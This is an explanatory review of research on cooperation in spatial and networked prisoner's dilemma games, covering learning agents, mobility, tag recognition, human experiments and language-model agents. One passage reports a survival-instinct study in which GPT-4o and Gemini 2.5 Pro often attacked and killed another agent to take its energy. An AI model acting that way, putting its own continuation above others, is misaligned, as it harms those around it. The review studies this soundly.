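Q-learning agents, as described earlier, keep a table that rates each action, with a row for each situation. When an agent in situation s takes action a, earns a payoff π and ends up in a new situation, s′, it updates its rating for that action, Q(s, a), as follows:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + γ × highest rating in row s′).

The learning rate α sets how much the latest experience counts, and γ sets how much the agent values what it expects to earn later. Mangold and colleagues used α = 0.75 and γ = 0.8. Suppose an agent starts with all its ratings at zero, then cooperates and earns 3 in every round. Its rating for cooperating is 2.25 after one round and about 4.2 after two, and it approaches 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If its neighbours then all defect, the rating falls by 15% a round and takes five rounds to drop below half its earlier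 value.

In Mangold and colleagues' model, the situation s is only the agent's own last strategy, cooperator or defector. The table does not record what any neighbour did, so agents cannot learn tit-for-tat or any other retaliation. They live on a 100 by 100 grid with some empty cells, and each cell has four neighbours. The payoffs are R = 1 and P = S = 0, with T = 1.4 in the runs with movement. The researchers gave the agents three sets of actions.

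In the first set, an agent could cooperate, defect or try to move. Mobility was the probability that an attempt to move succeeded if there was an empty cell to move into. An agent that moved played in its new place, while one that failed to move skipped its turn. Changing mobility barely changed cooperation.

Mangold and colleagues describe this small effect in two ways. They write that cooperation decreases when agents are mobile, but also that it is lowest when mobility is close to zero, except on a nearly full grid. The two statements are consistent if the first compares agents that can choose to move with agents that lack that option. Mangold and colleagues stress the second statement and attribute the low cooperation to agents that try to move and fail. If such an agent is a cooperator, its neighbours exploit it and learn that defecting is rewarded.

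When these learners had no option to move, cooperation didn't fall to zero even at high temptation. With P = S = 0, an agent whose neighbours all defect earns nothing whatever it does, so it has no lasting reason to prefer defection. In a stricter dilemma, with P above S, defecting would earn it more, so the surviving cooperation may depend on these payoffs.

In the second set, agents could only copy their best-scoring neighbour or try to move, and cooperation survived mainly at low mobility near the percolation threshold. Around that density, a little movement raised cooperation above the level in a motionless population, but at lower densities it reduced cooperation.

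The agents that chose to move were mostly defectors, and those that chose to copy were mostly cooperators, although both types were given the same rules. A defector that moves can find new cooperators to exploit, which raises its rating for moving, so the defectors seem to have learned something like roving. When mobility was high, defectors entered clusters of cooperators and briefly outscored them, and the rest of the cluster copied the defectors. When mobility was low, clusters held together.

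Vainstein and colleagues had found a similar curve for memoryless agents that copied and then moved. Their agents all updated at once under a fixed rule, while Mangold and colleagues' agents acted one at a time and learned when to copy. The agreement suggests that the benefit of slow movement near the threshold doesn't depend on simultaneous updating. It is weaker evidence about learning in general, because the learners' main action was the same copy-the-best rule.

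The third set added "persist", which keeps an agent's strategy and position unchanged. Cooperation rose and appeared at low mobility just below the percolation threshold, where almost everyone had defected before. Persisting agents formed a barrier around the copying agents, which then had fewer defectors to copy. The persisting agents benefited from having cooperators beside them. For example, a defector that moves in beside three cooperators converts all three if they all copy it, but only one if the other two persist. Fast-moving populations still tended to defect.

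Part of the gain may be a side effect of how often agents tried to move by accident. In the last two sets, agents took a random action 15% of the time, so an agent that preferred to copy tried to move by accident in 7.5% of its turns when it had two actions and in 5% when it had three.

Defectors that learn where to move don't always pursue cooperators. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed 448 cooperators and 192 defectors on a ring of 64 patches. The agents' strategies were fixed, but they could learn where to move. Cooperators produced a resource that everyone consumed, and agents could observe how rich and how crowded nearby patches were, but not who was a cooperator. When only cooperators learned, they formed tight clusters around the richest patches. When only defectors learned, they spread out more evenly than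 they would have by moving randomly.

Clustering lowered the total payoff here. When only cooperators learned, the total was about 20% lower than under random movement, because crowding reduced payoffs more than the extra resources raised them. In the prisoner's dilemma models, cooperators gain from having more cooperating neighbours. Learning to find cooperators may therefore help or hurt, depending on whether crowding lowers payoffs in the model.

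### Recognising a partner after a move

Tit-for-tat requires an agent to recognize its partner, but agents that move keep meeting strangers. One solution is to judge strangers by a visible mark. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Demographic Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Namekata and Namekata added such marks, called tags, to Epstein's model of births and deaths. Their agents often jumped to a random empty cell on the 30 by 30 grid and often played partners from anywhere on it.

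Under these conditions, memoryless cooperators almost never survived alongside defectors. After 500 periods, cooperators remained in one of 30 runs in one setting and in none of the 30 runs in each of the others.

The researchers then replaced the cooperators with reciprocators. A reciprocator cooperates the first time it meets a given tag. After that, it treats anyone with that tag as the last holder of the tag treated it. In some versions it also keeps a list of up to ten recent partners with whom it shared mutual cooperation, and it always cooperates with them. The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which some reciprocators were still cooperating at the end:

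| What reciprocators could use | 4 tags | 10 tags |
|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 0 | 7 |
| Tags and a list of partners | 5 | 12 |
| As above, and taking wealth from listed partners to avoid death | 8 | 20 |
| As above, and leaving wealth to listed partners at death from old age | 18 | 18 |

More tags probably help because reciprocators cannot tell apart agents with the same tag. If a defector with tag 2 exploits a reciprocator, the reciprocator defects against the next agent with tag 2, who may be another reciprocator. Children usually inherit their parent's tag, and in a typical run most reciprocators came to share one or two tags. Other tags later replaced these, and the population shrank to very few agents around the time of each replacement.

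The memory a reciprocator needs doesn't grow with the population, because it stores one fact per tag and up to ten partners. In a well-mixed population, Grim may need to remember everyone.

The evidence for recognition alone is modest, however. A run counted as a success if even one reciprocator was still cooperating at the end, and the biggest improvements came when listed partners shared wealth, which is a form of insurance. In two harder settings, where agents played distant partners more often and needed more wealth to reproduce, cooperation survived in at most one run out of 30 unless dying agents also left wealth to their partners.

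In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma*, Morozov and Feigel (2026) also let agents treat different opponents differently, but without a grid or movement. An agent's probability of cooperating depends on the opponent, so it can be high for one group and close to zero for another. In the usual simulation, each agent has the same probability of cooperating with everyone.

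In Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026), Morozov gives the payoffs as T = 20, R = 10, P = 0 and S = −10. When everyone has the same probability, a simulated population collapses into defection within about 500 generations.

Recognition can prevent this. For example, suppose a new type of player appears among defectors. It cooperates with its own kind and defects against everyone else, so it earns 10 from each meeting with its own kind and 0 from defectors. The defectors earn 0 from everyone, so the new type does better as soon as two of its members meet. Tit-for-tat players start at a disadvantage because each loses 10 in its first round with every defector.

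The weakness is that a defector can imitate members of the group and earn 20 from each member it exploits, twice what members earn from one another. Morozov says in the interview that opponents might hide or blur the features others recognise, but leaves that question to future research.

Cooperation did not always win in the simulations. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) shows two populations over 2,000 generations. One switched abruptly to nearly complete cooperation and stayed there despite new defecting mutants, while the other collapsed into defection. Morozov also describes longer cycles in which a dominant group lasts until a new mutant displaces it. If the members of a dominant group don't cooperate with one another, the population collapses.

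The model requires consistent recognition over many encounters. If recognition depends on appearance, movement may do little harm, because agents keep their appearance when they move. If it depends on a record of behaviour, agents that wander on a large grid will meet many new neighbours for whom they have no record. Testing this would require putting opponent-specific agents on a grid and letting them move.

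Recognizing opponents can also help defectors. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports that telling learning agents who their opponent was hindered cooperation. Exploitation was risky when defectors lacked this information, because they couldn't tell cooperators from agents that would retaliate. Once defectors could identify their opponents, they only had to learn to defect against the partner they had selected. Agents relied less on identity when they could see an opponent's last five or ten actions.

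### Results that hold across rules

Whether agents follow a fixed or a learned rule for copying neighbours, slow random movement can help cooperation near the percolation threshold, and fast random movement lets defectors into clusters of cooperators. Neither result extends to agents that don't copy their neighbours' strategies. In Mangold and colleagues' study, agents that learned from payoffs barely responded to mobility.

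For reciprocators, the number of rounds two partners play before one leaves matters more than mobility itself. The border condition of δ > 0.6 requires partners to play more than 2.5 rounds together on average. Champagne-Ruel and colleagues' agents always played 2,000 rounds together, so swapping places could not weaken their threat of retaliation. Neighbours on a grid that is 90% full stay together for at least five rounds on average even if they try to move every round, so random steps there should leave the threat intact. Long jumps on a sparse grid would often end a partnership after a round or two.

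Leaving bad neighbours also helps agents with and without memory. It helped Walk Away agents and Helbing and Yu's agents, which keep no record of their partners, and Majeski and colleagues' agents, which remember one round. But the benefit depends on agents responding to how others treat them. Mangold and colleagues' learners could choose when to move, but their tables had no entry for a neighbour's defection, and those that learned to move were mostly defectors. Ku and colleagues' learners tracked how many neighbours cooperated but couldn't move. An agent with both abilities might learn to leave defectors, or to seek out cooperators and exploit them.

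## Whether people and language models behave like the simulated agents

Every agent described so far follows a rule that a researcher wrote, even when the rule is a way of learning. People and language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, have their own habits of play. If the simulation results are general, some of them should also appear among these players, which nobody gave an update rule.

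### People who stay put

Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues published the largest experiment with people in 2012, and *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) describes its design. The experiment used two networks. On the first, 625 people occupied a wrapped 25 by 25 grid, and each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. On the second, 604 people had between two and 16 partners each. Simulations in which agents copy their partners had predicted more cooperation on the second network, because many players can copy a successful cooperator who has many partners. But cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on both networks.

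The payoffs were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, which is the same game as T = 1.43 with R = 1. With four neighbours, scores rank in the same order as at T = 1.4, so copy-the-best agents would behave identically at both values of T. Roughly 39% of those agents cooperate in the long run on a full grid, which is close to the human figure.

The match is weak evidence that people copy, though. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also ran versions in which they reshuffled everyone's neighbours each round. That should destroy clusters, and memoryless agents that copy high earners would nearly all end up defecting. But people's average cooperation was only about 8 percentage points lower than with fixed neighbours, on both networks.

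Smaller experiments also found little effect of network shape. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, had groups of 24 people play a public goods game with their neighbours on five networks, ranging from separate, tightly knit groups to random links, and found no significant difference in average contributions between the networks. When they added artificial players who always contributed everything, the positive effect reached only those players' direct neighbours, whereas a successful strategy in a copying model can spread across the grid.

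One experiment did find that fixed networks help people cooperate. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2014 study by Rand and colleagues, who arranged people in rings with two, four or six neighbours each. Cooperators paid a cost c per neighbour to give each neighbour a benefit b. Cooperation lasted when b/c was greater than the number of neighbours, which means that the benefit from one cooperating neighbour exceeded the cost of cooperating with all of them. With the same payoffs, cooperation did not last when partners changed at random.

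Most of these experiments make each person choose one action for all neighbours. A player who wants to punish a defector must also punish every cooperating neighbour, which is the problem Boyd and Richerson identified in groups. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) notes that letting people choose separately for each neighbour has raised cooperation on fixed networks. This restriction may therefore partly explain the weak effect of network shape.

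### Reacting instead of copying

Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010), in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, studied how people on a grid choose whether to cooperate. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* describes the set-up, in which 169 students in Madrid each had eight neighbours and played for payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0 euro cents. Many players were what researchers now call moody conditional cooperators. After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, but after defecting, they usually defected again. Others cooperated or defected almost regardless of what their neighbours did.

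*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated this mixture of players. The network's structure did not change the level of cooperation compared with a well-mixed population.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose everyone cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.4x after cooperating, where x is the share of neighbours who cooperated, and with probability 0.2 after defecting. If a fraction c of a well-mixed population cooperates in one round, the fraction in the next round is

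c(0.4 + 0.4c) + 0.2(1 − c).

Cooperation starts at 60%, falls to 46%, 38% and 33% in the next three rounds, and settles at about 29%. The number of neighbours does not affect these figures, because the expected share of cooperators is the same among four neighbours as among 16. The probabilities used here are invented, but the resulting decline resembles the one seen in people.

The calculation also shows how people differ from agents that only copy. Those agents cannot recover once everyone defects, but the players return to cooperation on their own one time in five after defecting, so a bad round has no lasting effect.

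Researchers disagree about whether people ever copy high earners. In a 2014 analysis of several grid experiments, Grujić and colleagues concluded that players ignore their neighbours' earnings. But *Do people imitate when making decisions?* (2020) compared two versions of a 50-round game on a 4 by 4 grid, one in which people saw only their neighbours' choices and one in which they also saw their neighbours' earnings. Those who saw earnings did imitate more successful neighbours, and did so more when the difference in earnings was larger. Copying may therefore depend partly on whether people can see what their neighbours earn.

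The way people update their choices does not seem to produce the cooperative clusters in the simulations. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* analysed 400 players in groups of 16, with fixed neighbours in fifteen groups and new neighbours every round in the other ten. People updated their choices in a consistent way in both settings, and this did not promote cooperation on networks.

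### People who can move

Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, ran what they believed was the first laboratory test of movement on a grid. They recruited 80 students in Lausanne for four sessions of 20. Each session consisted of two 50-round games on a wrapped 8 by 8 grid with a density of about 0.31. Players knew only that each game would last between 30 and 60 rounds.

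In each round, each player chose whether to cooperate and whether to step into an adjacent empty cell. Everyone then played all their neighbours, up to eight, with T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Players saw their neighbours' current choices but not their earnings or identities.

Cooperation began at about 40% and settled at about 20%. Small groups of cooperators formed by chance but fell apart within a few rounds, because the cooperators on the edge were exploited and either defected or moved away.

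Both cooperators and defectors tried to be near cooperators. They moved less when they had more cooperating neighbours, and most when they had about as many cooperating neighbours as defecting ones. The average number of neighbours rose from 2.4 to about 4. Movement was common at first, but by the end only 10% to 20% of players moved in a given round.

This is too little movement for partners separating to explain the failure. With these payoffs, Grim deters a permanent defector when the chance of another meeting is at least one third. If each partner leaves with a probability of 0.1 to 0.2, a pair lasts another round with a probability of at least 0.64. But players had no labels, so they could not keep a record of a particular partner, and they could not defect against one neighbour alone.

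Rand and colleagues' condition offers another explanation. A player who cooperates here loses 2 per neighbour and gives that neighbour 6, so the ratio of benefit to loss is 3. That ratio is higher than the average number of neighbours at the start but not at the end. Players may have made cooperation harder to sustain by gathering together.

Antonioni and colleagues stress that a player who moves cannot choose which ties to cut. Walk Away has the same weakness on a crowded grid. In earlier experiments on networks without a spatial layout, people could drop and add partners one at a time, and cooperation rose.

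The study had no comparison group that was unable to move. Its conclusion that movement made no noticeable difference comes from comparing the final cooperation rate of 20% with earlier experiments on full grids, which used different payoffs and numbers of neighbours. The option to move did not sustain cooperation in this setting, but the study cannot measure how much movement raised or lowered it.

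Other ways of moving have had different results. In *Sustained cooperation by running away from bad behavior*, Efferson, Roca and colleagues found in a behavioural experiment that migration helped to sustain cooperation. *Mobility and Cooperation* found that when people in public goods experiments could change groups, cooperative players kept fleeing from less cooperative ones, who tried to follow them and benefit from their contributions. This resembles the chases in Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki's simulations.

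### Language models on fixed networks

Han and colleagues repeated Rand's experiment in 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They told each model to pretend to be a human player and gave it its neighbours' choices and scores after every round. People had cooperated more in a fixed ring than with random partners, but GPT-4 did the opposite. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs, often alternating between high and low cooperation between rounds.

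Later models responded more like people in aggregate. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the 2012 experiment with language models on the same two networks. They tested nine models whose weights are public and found very different levels of cooperation. They then used the one closest to the human data, a version of Meta's Llama 4, for most of the analysis. The table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated:

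| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, reshuffled each round | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven network, reshuffled each round | 32% | 36% |

Like people's cooperation, the model's fell early and then levelled off, and it was similar on the two fixed networks. Part of this agreement between the model and people comes from choosing the best match out of nine on the grid. The uneven network is a fairer test. On that network, fixed neighbours raised cooperation among people but lowered it for the model.

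Individual behaviour matched less well. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points for people and 7 for the model's agents. If every agent had cooperated at random 29% of the time for 50 rounds, it would have been about 6, so the model's agents barely differed from one another beyond chance.

The model also reacted differently to its neighbours than people did. On the fixed grid, an agent that had just defected was less likely to cooperate when more of its neighbours had cooperated, the reverse of the human pattern. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought the model closer to people on some measures but did not correct these reactions. Giving agents different personas had no consistent effect.

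Network shape mattered more in *NetworkGames* (2025), which gave language-model agents different personality types. Small-world networks, where a few long-distance links join otherwise local neighbourhoods, made cooperation less stable. The study attributes this to defection spreading along these links. Long jumps on a grid create similar links, but the agents in *NetworkGames* did not move.

### Language models that move

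The test most similar to the moving-agent simulations in earlier sections is in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026). It placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a square 500 units wide whose edges wrap around. In each of 500 steps, every agent chose whether to cooperate and how far to move, up to 20 units in any direction. Each agent played everyone within 50 units, and closer partners counted for more. The payoffs were T = 2, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −2, so an agent did better alone than among defectors.

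The prompt told agents to maximise their total payoff and gave each one random scores for five personality traits. It also showed what each neighbour was currently doing. The researchers varied how many past meetings with each neighbour the prompt listed:

| Past meetings listed | Cooperation | Average number of neighbours | Cooperation without personality scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 17.6 | 96% |
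| 1 | 26% | 3.8 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.7 | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 2.5 | 51% |

Agents without memory gathered into large cooperative clusters. When agents remembered one past meeting, clusters repeatedly formed and collapsed. When they remembered three, they mostly defected and spread out more thinly than if they had been scattered at random, which would give each agent about 3.1 neighbours.

This is the opposite of what we would expect from reciprocity, since Grim and tit-for-tat need a record of past meetings. Hishiki and colleagues found that the agents' written reasons became more negative as the record grew, even in the first 30 steps. They compare the result to a trap in which memories of past defections keep players retaliating against each other.

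The set-up may have made that trap more likely. Half the agents began as defectors, and the program flipped 3% of choices at random, so most records would soon contain a defection. An agent could remember which neighbour had defected against it, but it had to make the same choice towards all its neighbours, so it could respond only by defecting against all of them or moving away.

Cooperators tended to drift towards the upper right and defectors to the left. Hishiki and colleagues suggest this reflects a bias in how the model picks directions rather than strategy. Drifting together may have helped cooperators stay in contact, as it did for the simulated flocks. The study had no version in which agents stood still, so it does not show whether movement helped cooperation. It also tested only one model.

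Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30 by 30 grid, as Epstein had done. An agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed, and died when it ran out. Agents could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The population could not exceed 60.

In a separate test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source of it. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared in 83%. Adding one sentence that described the situation as a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per model.

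The game differs from a repeated prisoner's dilemma because an attack kills the victim, so the victim cannot retaliate and the pair never meets again. The results are therefore better evidence of differences between models under the same rules than of how models cooperate over repeated encounters.

Agents can also leave partners without having a position in space. In Tonini and Galke (2025), *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas and could end any match early to save rounds for other opponents. Two of the three models cooperated most when repeated play was combined with competition between teams. Every version allowed agents to leave, so the study does not isolate the effect of leaving.

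### Larger groups and larger populations

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had each of three models write strategies in words, with either a selfish or a collective aim, and turn them into code. The code then played in groups of up to 256, so the researchers did not have to ask a model for every move.

They also simulated 512 users who could switch to the models and aims that earned others more. Selfish strategies dominated the larger groups. In a public goods game, groups of four ended up with 65% of the possible gains from cooperation, and groups of 64 with 4%. In a game about sharing a limited resource, the figures were 91% and 15%.

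The population was 512 in both cases, so this result concerns the number of players in one game. In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute also changed with group size. Each contribution was doubled and shared equally among the group, so a contributor got back half of its unit in a group of four but 3% in a group of 64. Martínez-Martínez and Normann kept such incentives constant in their experiment with people, and cooperation still fell with group size.

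*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) kept the group at six and changed the population. Six players decided over ten rounds how much to pay into a shared pool, and if the pool missed its target, they risked losing their remaining money. Most of the five models paid about an equal share however large the risk was, and four of the five paid even when there was no risk.

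The researchers then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread if users copied higher earners. With a population of six, everyone played in the same group, where whoever paid least always earned most, so the model that paid least spread. With 30, at moderate and high risk, the calculation favoured a model that paid exactly its share. Groups with more such players reached the target more often, and their members' higher payoffs now counted in comparisons with agents in other groups. This agrees with Nowak and colleagues' finding that reciprocators do badly in very small populations.

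### What each test varied

| Study | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Movement | Population size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, people | Yes | None | About 600 on both networks |
| Antonioni and colleagues, people | Yes | Always allowed | Always 20 |
| Han and colleagues, models | Yes | None | 8 or 25, with different numbers of rounds |
| Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, models | Yes | None | About 600 on both networks |
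| Hishiki and colleagues, models | Yes | Always allowed | Always 100 |
| Tonini and Galke, models | Yes | Could leave a match, no grid | Always 6 |
| Masumori and Ikegami, models | No | Always allowed | Changed during runs, with a cap of 60 |
| Willis and colleagues, models | No | None | Always 512 when strategies spread; group size varied |
| Huynh and colleagues, models | No | None | 6 or 30 |

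None of these studies compares players who can move with otherwise identical players who cannot. Only Huynh and colleagues vary population size without changing the number of players in a game or the number of rounds. No study in the table combines movement, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and several population sizes.

The number of model replies required is one likely obstacle. Hishiki and colleagues' design needs a reply from the model for each agent at each step, or 50,000 replies per run. Testing 100, 400 and 1,600 agents at the same density, with no movement, random movement and chosen movement, would take about 31 million replies for ten runs of each combination. Willis and colleagues' method would need far fewer, because each model could write its rules for playing and moving once, and that code could run on grids of any size. However, it would test the strategies that models plan in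 advance, which may differ from how they react during a game.
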